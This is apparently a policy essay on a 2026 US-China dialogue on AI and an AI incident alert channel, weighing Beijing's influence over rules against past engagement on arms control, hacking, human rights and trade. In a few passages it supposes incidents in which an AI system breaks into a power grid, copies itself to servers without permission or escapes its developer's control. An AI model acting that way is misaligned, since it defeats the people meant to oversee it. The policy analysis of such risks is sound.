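The American and Chinese documents from September match almost sentence for sentence on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. Apart from the order of the countries' names, the main differences are that Beijing wrote "AI" where Washington wrote "SI", and that the next exchange was due "in" November rather than "by" November. The two governments presumably negotiated one text, and each then used its own name for the technology.

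Washington has little support for its claim that both sides accepted "super intelligence". On 29 September, Trump signed an order telling the US government to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence". CCTV News covered the order a few days later, but it presented the new name as Trump's and kept calling the talks an AI dialogue. In the September readout that Stan quotes, Chinese officials described Trump himself as talking about "AI". They had relented a little by November, when Xinhua reported that Trump wanted more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", but the same report still quoted Xi as using the term artificial intelligence.

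The disagreement matters slightly more than it seems to, because negotiators will have to write down what the alert channel covers. Superintelligence in the researchers' sense does not yet exist. If officials took the American label literally, an "SI incident" might exclude an accident involving an ordinary model, and they would have almost nothing to report through the channel. Washington clearly does not mean the label that way.

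Xi said in public at the White House that the two countries should ensure AI development is "always under human control", and his phrase got more attention than anything the Americans published. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) used it in the headline and described the leaders' comments as their first joint response to warnings that AI could threaten humanity. China also released its readout of Thursday's talks at least 15 hours before the White House published its fact sheet late on Friday. Until then, journalists had only the Chinese account of what Trump had said in private, according to which he wanted to "strengthen cooperation on AI".

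However, the phrase is a poor example of the Party spreading its own ideas. Roytburg points out that Xi was echoing speakers at the Security Council the day before, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Almost any government could endorse the phrase, because it does not specify which people should be in control, or of what. Bessent made a similar point in the 10 November speech that The Straits Times covered, saying that the dialogue should help to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Pentagon policy has used similar language since 2012, requiring weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

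The most substantial claim about the November summit comes only from the American side. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Bessent called the agreement a major achievement of the trip. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An AI system that chose targets during an operation that people had already approved would break the first rule but might satisfy the second, narrower one. Xinhua mentioned neither version, whereas in 2024 both governments published the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Until Beijing confirms the new commitment, nobody can hold China to it, and it would be premature to say that American wording prevailed.

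Beijing seems to have had more success with its wording for the relationship as a whole. Both governments now say they are building a constructive relationship of "strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Xi has promoted "strategic stability" heavily and in November called the effort to build it unprecedented. Fairness and reciprocity sound more like Washington's contribution, since the White House titled its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Chinese diplomats may well quote the phrase when they object to a future American policy, as they could with "core interests", but it contains no rules for building or using AI.

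The dialogue's stated purpose could matter more. According to China's readout, Xi proposed in the Oval Office that the two sides exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits". The same pairing then appeared in the White House fact sheet, though it is unclear which side first suggested it. Including benefits gives Chinese officials a reason to bring up access to chips and models in a dialogue that Bessent has presented as mainly about safety.

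AI talks with Washington have so far won Beijing few visible concessions. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in September, but neither government listed any among the AI outcomes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy with a licence. Private bargains are possible, particularly as Bessent also negotiates tariffs with China, but the tariff cuts announced in September covered only "nonsensitive" goods. The next chance to exchange concessions is the meeting expected in Miami in mid-December, where the leaders may decide the future of their tariff truce.

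The White House has also tried to stop the dialogue from becoming a source of global rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). While this remains American policy, Beijing cannot easily use an agreement with Washington as the first draft of a UN text, though a later president might be more willing to accept global rules.

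### What each form of cooperation would give Beijing

Track 2 talks, which commit no government to anything, give Beijing almost no power to write rules. Scholars may agree on terms that diplomats later adopt, but American scholars have as much chance to influence those terms as Chinese scholars do.

An official dialogue gives Beijing more standing and a say over the agenda, but as long as the two sides only exchange views, there is no joint text for Beijing to influence. Each additional meeting also adds less to Beijing's standing. The first American president to discuss AI risk with Xi may have conceded something, but after three summits in one year, Washington concedes very little by holding a November session of an existing dialogue.

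An alert channel could give Beijing no added influence or a modest amount, depending on how negotiators define an incident. They would need a definition to draw up a list of reportable incidents, though not to set up a telephone line. China's regulations on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, grade some attacks partly by how widely illegal or harmful information spreads from a hacked website. If the two governments copied that approach, a chatbot that published banned political material might count as a serious incident. American negotiators could avoid this by defining incidents by their technical or physical effects, such as an AI system breaking into another country's power grid or copying itself to servers without permission.

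The definitions may not exist yet, although Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News he understood that the channel was already operating.

Exchanging testing methods would give Beijing little power over rules if each country kept writing its own tests. American experts could study how a Chinese laboratory checks whether a model helps people make nerve agents, and ignore the laboratory's test questions about Party history. Leaks would then be a bigger worry than Beijing's influence. Beijing would gain more influence if the two sides agreed on a common set of tests, because other governments might treat that set as the world's default.

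How much a joint statement could help the Party depends on its length and subject. It is hard to see how the Party could use the Lima statement to defend censorship. A long statement on "AI safety" would be riskier unless negotiators named the dangers they had in mind, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Beijing would still gain some standing as a co-author.

Premise 3 is most convincing when applied to joint standards. Suppose the two governments published a common scale for grading AI risks. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so their products would follow the scale from the start, and a small regulator elsewhere would have good reason to adopt it instead of writing its own. Chinese officials would then have helped write a rule that reached dozens of countries. Support from both governments would also improve the scale's chances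 of becoming an ISO standard, though it would still need the votes of other national bodies. Whether the rule also restricted speech would depend on whether the scale listed political risks, as Framework 2.0 does.

A treaty would most clearly make Beijing a co-author of the rules, since neither side could change the text without the other's consent. But it would also face the most scrutiny, as 34 of the 100 senators could block it. A treaty could also be narrow. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council in September that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Roytburg). The United States and China have already promised not to develop such weapons, so the Party would gain little from another promise. A general treaty on AI governance would raise every problem that joint standards do and would be much harder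 to leave.

### Proposals for narrow technical talks

If the risk comes mostly from joint texts and bargains, governments can design talks that have neither. Between them, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), Castro (2025) and the RAND Corporation (2025) propose two main safeguards: exchanging technical practice without negotiating over it, and keeping export controls out of the talks.

In an exchange of this kind, American and Chinese specialists would explain to each other how they test a model for, say, the ability to find weaknesses in software. Each side could ask questions and adopt whatever it found useful, but they would not draft a joint document or have to agree on which method was better. Beijing would therefore have no wording to influence and nothing to present as a jointly written rule. A short, fixed list of topics would also limit Beijing's control of the agenda.

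Keeping export controls out of the talks is meant to prevent Beijing from trading safety promises for looser controls. Washington cannot stop Chinese officials from complaining about chips, as they did in Geneva, but it can refuse to bargain over them. Refusing would be easier if the officials in the talks had no authority over trade. The current dialogue grew out of talks between Bessent and He Lifeng, who both have that authority, so moving it to technical agencies would be a sensible precaution. Washington tightened chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit, which suggests that it can keep the subjects separate when it wants to, even without such a change.

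These safeguards suit the sharing of test methods better than they suit alerts. An alert channel needs some negotiation, because both governments have to know what an alert means and how to respond to one, and they could not settle that through a purely informal exchange. For alerts, a short technical definition is probably the best that negotiators can do.

Critics can reply that even the narrowest talks give Beijing standing. Even a meeting of engineers can be photographed, and Beijing can publish its own account of it, as it did in September. This is true, and no choice of format would prevent it. Some critics also fear that each step will make the next harder to refuse, until people who dismissed each one as too small to matter have accepted a joint rulebook. Between May and November, the two leaders went from agreeing to hold talks to a reported principle on military AI, and some senators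 already want global standards.

The worry that each step of cooperation will lead to the next is reasonable, and a better argument than the claim that a single meeting makes Beijing a legitimate author of AI rules. But it mostly supports deciding in advance where to stop. Washington could accept alerts and the exchange of test methods but refuse to write joint standards on anything that involves speech. Washington has rejected global governance at each summit so far, which suggests that one step does not automatically lead to the next.

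The 1975 Helsinki Final Act complicates both sides of this argument. The United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed the agreement, which accepted Europe's existing borders. Critics, including Ronald Reagan, said that it legitimised Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and Soviet leaders had wanted it largely for that reason. But Western governments had also insisted on human rights promises, which dissidents in Moscow and Prague cited against their own governments over the next decade. The Soviet Union gained standing from the agreement but came to regret those promises. Narrow technical talks on AI would keep Washington from agreeing to bad wording, but they would also produce no human rights promises for Chinese dissidents to cite.

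### Beijing's fear of containment

Chinese officials, for their part, suspect that Washington will use safety talks to hold China back. In the readout that Stan quotes, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". From Beijing's position, a safety agreement could be a trap in which the United States persuades China that models above a certain level are dangerous, then cites that shared judgement to justify denying China the chips needed to build them.

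Recent American conduct has given Beijing some grounds for this fear. Bessent said in May that the aim was to spread American practice around the world. The day after the Shenzhen summit, he said in the interview carried by AsiaOne that keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials also have a reason to exaggerate the fear, since calling export controls containment is a way of asking Washington to lift them.

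Dodge and Hochberg assume the opposite, that Beijing wants limits on AI because it is behind. Both views can be right about different limits. A freeze on the most advanced American models would help China catch up. A ban on anyone passing a level American companies had already reached would keep China behind, and so would safety tests that only the richest laboratories could afford. Beijing is therefore likely to support the freeze and resist the ban and the tests.

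This fear weakens premise 3 somewhat, because Chinese officials would have less reason to be wary of safety talks if the talks reliably increased Beijing's influence. It also makes Beijing less likely to accept the proposed safeguards, since talks without a joint text or any discussion of chips would offer it little of what it most wants. Chinese officials might refuse to attend, or send people with no authority. Their request in July for technical engagement suggests that they still see some value in such talks, perhaps because they too would like to know when an American model has escaped its developer's control.

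## Whether engagement has changed Chinese conduct in other fields

Since the 1990s, Western governments have drawn China into trade, treaties and regular talks, a policy usually called engagement. It helped change Chinese conduct on nuclear testing, arms exports and tariffs, but it did not loosen the Party's control over speech. This record gives mixed support to premise 4, the claim that cooperation will not change Chinese conduct enough to make up for the influence Beijing gains.

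How much Chinese conduct would have to change to justify cooperation depends on how much influence over AI rules the cooperation gives Beijing. An alert channel that gave Beijing almost no say over the rules might be worth having if Chinese officials used it honestly even once. A joint standard would have to achieve much more, because it would give Beijing more say.

### Socialisation, bargains and display

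Socialisation is a change in what a government wants or thinks proper that comes from taking part in an institution rather than from rewards or threats. Suppose that China announced, after years of arms control talks, that it had stopped selling missiles. If it stopped because its officials had come to think such sales dangerous, or unworthy of a great power, the talks would have socialised them. If it stopped because Washington had promised to lift sanctions, that would be a bargain, and China might resume sales once the sanctions were gone. If a state company went on shipping parts, the announcement would be only for show.

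Critics of cooperation mostly expect Beijing to appear to change its conduct and get credit for it without actually changing. China might also follow rules in return for rewards or to avoid punishment. That can be worthwhile, but someone has to maintain the rewards or threats. This kind of compliance may also become more durable. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* treats strategic calculation as one possible route to socialisation, since officials who first follow a rule for gain may later follow it out of habit.

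The most thorough search for socialisation in Chinese policy is by Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist. Johnston, in *Social States* (2008), studied Chinese diplomats in international security bodies between 1980 and 2000, and looked for three processes:

- Mimicking: newcomers copy what others do because they do not yet know how the institution works.
- Social influence: they seek approval and avoid disapproval, without necessarily changing their minds.
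- Persuasion: they come to believe that the others are right.

Rosemary Foot, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, points out in a review that Johnston counts behaviour as social influence if it fits a group's norms, even when beliefs have not changed. Social influence in this sense is close to display. But a government that gives up a weapons test to protect its reputation has made a sacrifice that a government only putting on a display would avoid.

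### Nuclear tests and landmines

Johnston looked for agreements that limited China's military power and that other governments had not paid or forced it to join, because such agreements are hard to explain with a theory based only on power or bargaining. Ambrosetti (2010), a French political scientist who reviewed the book, reports that Johnston used more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and foreign practitioners, and numerical measures of China's growing participation in arms control.

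In 1980, China joined the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where states negotiate arms control treaties. Its diplomats began by copying others. They learned to write working papers and argue on technical grounds instead of making speeches, and the foreign ministry built up a group of arms control specialists. As the talks became faster and more complex, these specialists took the lead in coordinating Chinese policy, despite rivals in the army and the nuclear weapons industry. By the 1990s, some Chinese officials had a professional stake in arms control.

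The 1996 test ban treaty shows what engagement could achieve. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so a ban on all nuclear explosions would leave it with far less data. It kept testing once or twice a year during the negotiations but signed on the first day, 24 September, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018). Johnston says Chinese diplomats looked for compromises because they wanted China to be seen as a responsible power and because non-Western governments had joined in condemning its tests. China also accepted stricter rules on landmines that year, although its army sold mines for profit. Eric Arnett of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute says the test ban "marked a watershed" in Chinese arms control policy.

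China may instead have signed the nuclear test ban because it already had the data it needed, having held its last declared test in July 1996. Ambrosetti also doubts that anyone can separate concern for reputation from concern for power, since a good reputation brings a government resources. He is most critical of Johnston's claim that the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific, persuaded Chinese officials that cooperation could make them safer. Much of the evidence for this claim comes from official statements and press coverage, and Chinese leaders might have joined the forum to counter American pressure.

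Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that Johnston's interviews were anonymous and ended in 2001, and criticizes him for ignoring how the other participants changed. *Pathways to socialisation* (2022) finds it hard to tell who is socialising whom, because the United States and China each accept some international norms and contest others. A critic of AI talks could reasonably worry that the talks would change the habits of American officials rather than Chinese ones.

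Johnston's best supported claim is still that social influence changed China's conduct on nuclear testing, because the change required a sacrifice and outsiders could largely observe it. But the change was incomplete. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test ban treaty, which is one reason it is not in force, as the Arms Control Association explains. American officials have since accused China of secretly conducting very small tests, which Beijing denies.

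China refused to join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and it has never accepted limits on the size of its nuclear arsenal. Frank Klotz, a senior nuclear official under Obama, said that China did "not appear the least bit interested" in formal talks on the subject, according to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019). China's arsenal has roughly doubled since then.

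### Nuclear and missile exports

In the early 1980s, China criticised the international rules against spreading nuclear weapons and missiles. By 2004, it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, and had published its own export controls. Evan Medeiros argues in *Reluctant Restraint* that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting part in persuading Chinese officials that proliferation was dangerous and in changing what China sold. Medeiros interviewed specialists in both countries and later advised President Obama on Asia.

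Much of the change began with bargains. The United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan in 1991 and 1993, and lifted them after China made promises about future sales. In 1997, China promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, and the United States agreed to activate a 1985 agreement that would let American companies sell reactors to China. But Chinese officials later wrote export controls into domestic law, and Medeiros describes the growth of an arms control community like the one Johnston studied. The bargains gave Chinese specialists rules to administer, which probably helped those rules outlast the original rewards.

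China's progress on nonproliferation was uneven. In his chapter titles, Medeiros calls China's entry into nuclear nonproliferation a "gradual engagement" but calls China a "reluctant participant" on missiles. Another chapter covers the "negative feedback" from American missile defence plans, which made Beijing less willing to cooperate. Washington still regularly sanctions Chinese companies it accuses of supplying missile parts to Iran or Pakistan.

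### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. It barred a Chinese agency from stealing a car maker's designs for a Chinese competitor, but not from breaking into the Pentagon's networks.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, gives the best-known estimate of what happened next. The company examined the activity of 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It found 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives monthly figures from the report: more than 70 in April 2014,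 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. On the day the report was released, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) said China appeared to be keeping its promise.

However, nearly half of that fall had happened by July 2015, two months before the agreement. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one of several causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces, bringing their hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain. FireEye had exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in February 2013, and the US Justice Department had charged five of the unit's officers in May 2014. By September 2015, Washington was openly preparing sanctions. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some Obama officials saw the decline as proof that their approach, which included such prosecutions,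 had worked.

FireEye's figures are also limited to what the company could see, mostly on its customers' networks, so they would have missed hackers who became better at hiding. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye often could not tell whether these groups wanted military or commercial secrets, because a file on navigation technology could serve both purposes.

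The improvement did not last. In November 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement. A month later, the Justice Department charged two men over a hacking campaign that had hit more than 45 technology companies, and linked them to China's civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors said the campaign had begun in about 2006, so it may never have stopped. By 2018 the two countries were also in a trade war, so China had less to lose by angering the United States.

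The central worry is about influence over rules, and there the agreement worked in Washington's favour by spreading an American norm. The leaders of the G20, including Xi, endorsed nearly the same promise in November 2015, though Beijing later seems to have broken the agreement.

### The EU's human rights dialogue

The best evidence for critics of engagement comes from the EU's regular talks with China on human rights, which began in 1995. European governments had backed resolutions criticising China at the UN Commission on Human Rights. In 1998 the EU stopped sponsoring them and relied mainly on confidential dialogue, so China heard the EU's criticism mostly in private.

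Katrin Kinzelbach's *The EU's Human Rights Dialogue with China* reconstructs the talks up to 2010 from interviews, internal memos and classified documents in the EU's archives, and concludes that the talks' effect was "tenuous if not counter-productive". An earlier version of the research, summarised in the Ludwig Boltzmann Institute of Fundamental and Human Rights' *Human Rights Dialogues as Instruments of EU Foreign Policy*, traced how particular Chinese concessions came about. It found that China had made only tactical concessions, in response to pressure rather than persuasion.

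*Underestimating Bad Faith* (Human Rights Watch, 2014) quotes Kinzelbach as writing that the talks served as "intensive training" for Chinese officials in how to answer and counter criticism. European officials accepted visits to detention centres that they knew Beijing had prepared for show, and let Chinese officials decide whom the EU could invite to seminars. In 2007, some European officials defended the dialogue by citing Chinese claims that executions had fallen, without checking the claims or asking whether the dialogue was responsible. That January, China's supreme court had regained the power to review every death sentence, which is a more obvious explanation for any decline.

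The EU–China human rights dialogue appears to have given Beijing legitimacy with little change in its conduct. Beijing could point to the talks as evidence that it took human rights seriously, and European governments had a reason to avoid public confrontation. The dialogue held its 40th session in June 2025. The EU's diplomatic service complained of the "ongoing deterioration of fundamental freedoms in China" in its account of that session, EEAS's *China* (2025). A European Parliament delegation that visited in May 2026 also referred to China's "deteriorating human rights situation" (European Parliament, 2026).

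Nobody can know whether conditions would have been worse without the talks. The EU was also an unusually weak negotiator, because its presidency rotated every six months and its members often contradicted one another. Sophie Richardson, Human Rights Watch's China director, observed in her review that governments that saw some benefit from their own dialogues also believed in raising human rights on other occasions. Kinzelbach wants the EU to use leverage to change how Beijing weighs gains and losses, according to GPPi (2014), the German research institute where she worked. One proposal was to offer to end the EU's arms embargo if China allowed an independent investigation of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Richardson doubted that the EU had the courage or persistence for that.

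The main lesson for AI is that Washington should not stop criticising Chinese censorship and surveillance in exchange for a dialogue, because Beijing could then gain much as it did from the EU. An alert channel does not require that concession, and so far neither government has published an agreement that includes it.

### Joining the World Trade Organization

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, after 15 years of negotiation. Beijing agreed to lower its tariffs and rewrote many laws in return for secure access to foreign markets.

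China kept a good part of the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. Johnston (2019) defends engagement in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, observing that Chinese tariffs are far lower than in the 1990s and that the largest drop came after China joined. Other barriers have changed less consistently. On the OECD's measures of how easily goods cross borders, China improved on five of 11 indicators between 2015 and 2017 and got worse on two. In services, barriers fell in eight of 22 sectors between 2014 and 2018 and rose in ten, but most of the increases were minor and the average barrier fell slightly. Johnston accepts that China still protects intellectual property poorly, takes foreign technology and regulates opaquely, and calls it only "moderately supportive" of the trade rules.

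American officials grew much more pessimistic. In January 2018, the US Trade Representative said that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO" on the terms it had accepted. *Perhaps No One Lost China* (Cato Unbound, 2018) calls this judgement remarkable.

A WTO dispute over films and books shows the limits of using trade rules to loosen the Party's control of information. In 2007, the United States complained that China let only state-approved companies import foreign films, books and music. It largely won in 2009, and China later agreed to admit 34 foreign films a year on revenue-sharing terms, up from 20. But the United States had not challenged China's right to censor imports, and censorship continued even as Hollywood sold more films there.

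Membership can also become more useful to Beijing over time. deLisle and Goldstein (2021) observe in *After Engagement* that under Xi, China has tried more assertively to influence institutions it had originally joined without challenging them. Someone judging engagement in 2005 would have missed this change. That is a good reason not to give Beijing a permanent role in writing AI standards just because its first delegations behave well.

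### The cases that opponents cite

In Force Distance Times, de la Bruyère and Picarsic support their case against AI cooperation with four examples of Chinese bad faith. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the general complaint more bluntly at a conference held by Kharon, a research company, saying the Party has no tradition of "integrity and keeping commitments". The four examples vary in strength and mostly concern theft or broken promises, not influence over rules.

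In 2006, China chose the American company Westinghouse's AP1000 nuclear reactor, with support from both governments. In 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with offenses that included stealing technical designs for the reactor's pipes and internal emails from Westinghouse in 2010, while the company was building reactors in China. By 2020, a Chinese state company had its own competing design. The alleged theft is serious, but none of the officers has stood trial, and the Chinese design also drew on the large amount of technology that China had bought from Westinghouse as part of the reactor sale. The case is a warning about leaks, and would be most relevant to AI if American companies shared models or detailed testing methods.

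The North Korea case bears more directly on who writes the rules. China has voted for UN sanctions on North Korea since 2006, and its veto lets it weaken them. In 2017 Washington wanted to end oil supplies to North Korea, but the Security Council only limited them. China then enforced the new sanctions fairly seriously for a time, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018. Enforcement later slackened. De la Bruyère and Picarsic note that the G7, the EU and three other countries asked China to stop helping sanctioned fuel reach North Korea, and say the request achieved nothing. China's part in the drafting clearly made the sanctions weaker, but the Council could not have imposed any over a Chinese veto.

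On climate, de la Bruyère and Picarsic contrast Beijing's many pledges with its record construction of coal power plants. Most of the pledges did not rule out that construction. In 2020, Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030 and that the country would have 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by that year. China reached the wind and solar target in 2024. It has done less well on a promise to reduce emissions per unit of economic output. Chinese leaders set targets that suited their industrial plans and often met them. This does not show that climate talks changed what they wanted, or that they treated every pledge as worthless.

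China's handling of the COVID-19 outbreak is the most troubling precedent for an AI alert channel. Since 2007, binding international health rules have required governments to notify the World Health Organization of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and to keep sharing information. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by early January 2020, but the authorities delayed publication. A Shanghai team released the sequence without permission on 11 January, and officials closed its laboratory the next day. China did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

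De la Bruyère and Picarsic go further and say that the virus probably came from a Chinese laboratory with American funding. That claim is unproven, and American intelligence agencies disagree about it, but the complaint about withheld information does not depend on it. When a dangerous bird flu called H7N9 appeared in 2013, China reported it and released its genetic sequences quickly, and the World Health Organization praised its openness. Officials had the same legal duty in 2020 but were much less open when the news was politically damaging, and a Chinese AI accident could put them in the same position.

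### Whether engagement failed

The wider argument about engagement goes back to a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article by Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two former Obama officials. They argued that American policymakers had repeatedly been wrong to expect trade and diplomacy to open China up, and much of Washington came to agree. In the usual story, as the Japan Times (2019) summarised it, engagement made China "richer but not freer".

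Johnston's 2019 reply has two main parts. The first is that there is no single American-led order for China to have accepted or rejected. Trade, arms control, human rights and other fields have separate sets of rules, some of which conflict. China strongly supports the UN and the principle of sovereignty, supports trade rules inconsistently, and uses sovereignty to resist rules on political rights.

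Johnston's second argument is that critics misstate the purpose of engagement. In 1997, President Bill Clinton said engagement should draw China into international arrangements in six areas: security partnerships, trade, arms control, the fight against terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston argues that China supported international norms more in 2019 than in 1997 in every area except human rights. He also quotes Clinton's secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, who said that progress on human rights would be gradual at best and "by no means inevitable".

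Johnston argues convincingly that the Clinton administration did not promise a democratic China. He has to account for Clinton's remark in early 1997 about growing liberty in China, "I just think it's inevitable," which he reads as a prediction of pressure on the Party, not of democracy. But the article mostly shows that Chinese conduct improved during engagement, not that engagement caused the improvement. China might, for example, have cut tariffs to make its own economy more efficient.

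The Clinton administration was most clearly wrong about information, the subject closest to AI rules. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, said in 1997 that fax machines, emails and satellite dishes were making it increasingly hard for China to suppress ideas. In 2000, Clinton compared controlling the internet to trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall". The Party built the world's most extensive internet censorship system anyway, and TC260-003 now extends the same controls to chatbots.

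Other defenders of engagement make more modest claims. MacroPolo (2019), a think tank, studied public sources from the Clinton years and found that the policy had successes even though it did not make Beijing a full partner. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed* answers a book by the Princeton scholar Aaron Friedberg, who thinks Washington underestimated the Party's resilience and ruthlessness. The article claims in its subtitle that engagement "just hasn't succeeded yet", but no evidence could refute that claim without a deadline for success.

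The two sides disagree less about premise 4 than their rhetoric suggests. Johnston accepts that political and civil rights in China did not improve, and that some got considerably worse under Xi. He defends engagement by arguing that Washington never made these rights a priority. That may answer the charge that engagement failed to deliver what was promised, but it is no reason to expect AI talks to reduce censorship.

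It is also unclear whether greater pressure would have worked. In 1993, Clinton made China's normal trading terms depend on progress in human rights, but he dropped the condition a year later without having achieved that progress. A contributor to *Did America Get China Wrong?* (2018) who had the job of carrying out the policy blamed its failure on Washington, not on stubbornness in Beijing. The threat was not credible, because carrying it out would also have hurt American companies.

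### When engagement worked

Engagement worked best when other governments asked China for a specific act that outsiders could check. Seismic stations can detect most nuclear tests, importers know what tariffs they pay, and security companies could at least estimate how often Chinese groups broke into their customers' networks. The EU, by contrast, asked for broad respect for human rights and then inspected places that Beijing had chosen. It would be hard to check whether China was reporting accidents through an AI alert channel, because an accident inside a Chinese laboratory might leave no trace abroad.

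Engagement also worked better when someone powerful in China wanted the change. Arms control gave the foreign ministry's specialists work and status. Premier Zhu Rongji used WTO membership to push through state-company reforms he already favoured. Xi may have wanted to rein in military hackers for reasons of his own. Foreign negotiators created only some of these interests, but they gave the people who held them leverage against their rivals.

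Pressure mattered too, especially when it came from several countries. Criticism of China's nuclear tests had more effect once developing countries joined in, and the threat of sanctions gave Beijing more reason to make its promise on hacking. The later hacking suggests that such promises need continued enforcement. For AI, that would mean deciding in advance what Washington would do if China concealed a serious incident, and getting other governments to say they would object too.

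In every successful case, Beijing could also comply without weakening the Party's hold on power. It could stop testing nuclear weapons, cut tariffs and restrain its hackers while censoring as much as before. Reporting an AI system that had escaped its developer's control might not threaten the Party's hold either, at least until an accident embarrassed the leadership, but dropping the political content from TC260-003's list of risks would weaken it.

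## Whether engagement has changed Chinese AI policy

Foreign contact has helped change which AI dangers Chinese experts discuss and which ones Chinese laboratories test for. It has had much less effect on what Chinese companies do or what regulators require of them. Premise 4 therefore looks stronger on AI than on nuclear testing or tariffs, although the AI record covers only about three years.

A change in Chinese AI policy counts fully against premise 4 if it followed foreign contact, if Chinese motives alone would not explain it, and if it has changed how companies or officials behave. Nothing China has done on AI so far clearly meets all three conditions.

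### What China joined and what it declined

Britain invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, which it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation because Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak defended it, saying a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include every leading AI power. China sent a vice minister and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with companies on testing models before release.

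Truss's worry was an early version of the objection, but nothing in the declaration resembles the Party's rules on political speech. The summit may have had more effect inside China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources, concludes that including Chinese experts in such events legitimised AI safety as a possible policy priority in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. Critics of cooperation usually worry instead that it will legitimise the Party's approach to AI abroad.

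China's later record is mixed, and so is America's:

| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| 2023 | American political declaration on military AI | Did not endorse | Wrote it |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement at the Seoul AI summit | Did not sign | Signed |
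| September 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, also in Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| February 2025 | Statement of the Paris AI summit | Signed | Did not sign |
| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, Spain | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

None of these texts is binding. China has been more willing to endorse broad statements about civilian AI than detailed ones about weapons, where it would have more to give up.

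The Lima statement is the exception, and people involved in unofficial talks give those talks some of the credit. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who has taken part in Track 2 talks on military AI, said the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue", according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Official pressure probably helped too. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

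But Beijing gave up little by making this promise. The Party guards its control over the armed forces, and Chinese leaders probably did not want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. The two governments published matching sentences in separate accounts of the meeting. The sentences did not define human control or provide a way to check it. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) incorrectly describes the result as a signed agreement that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. Two months before the meeting, China had stayed out of the Seoul blueprint, which contained a similar clause on nuclear weapons. Perhaps Beijing preferred to make the promise as Washington's equal. The principle on military AI that Bessent announced in November 2026 would go further, but Beijing has not confirmed it.

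### The Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes

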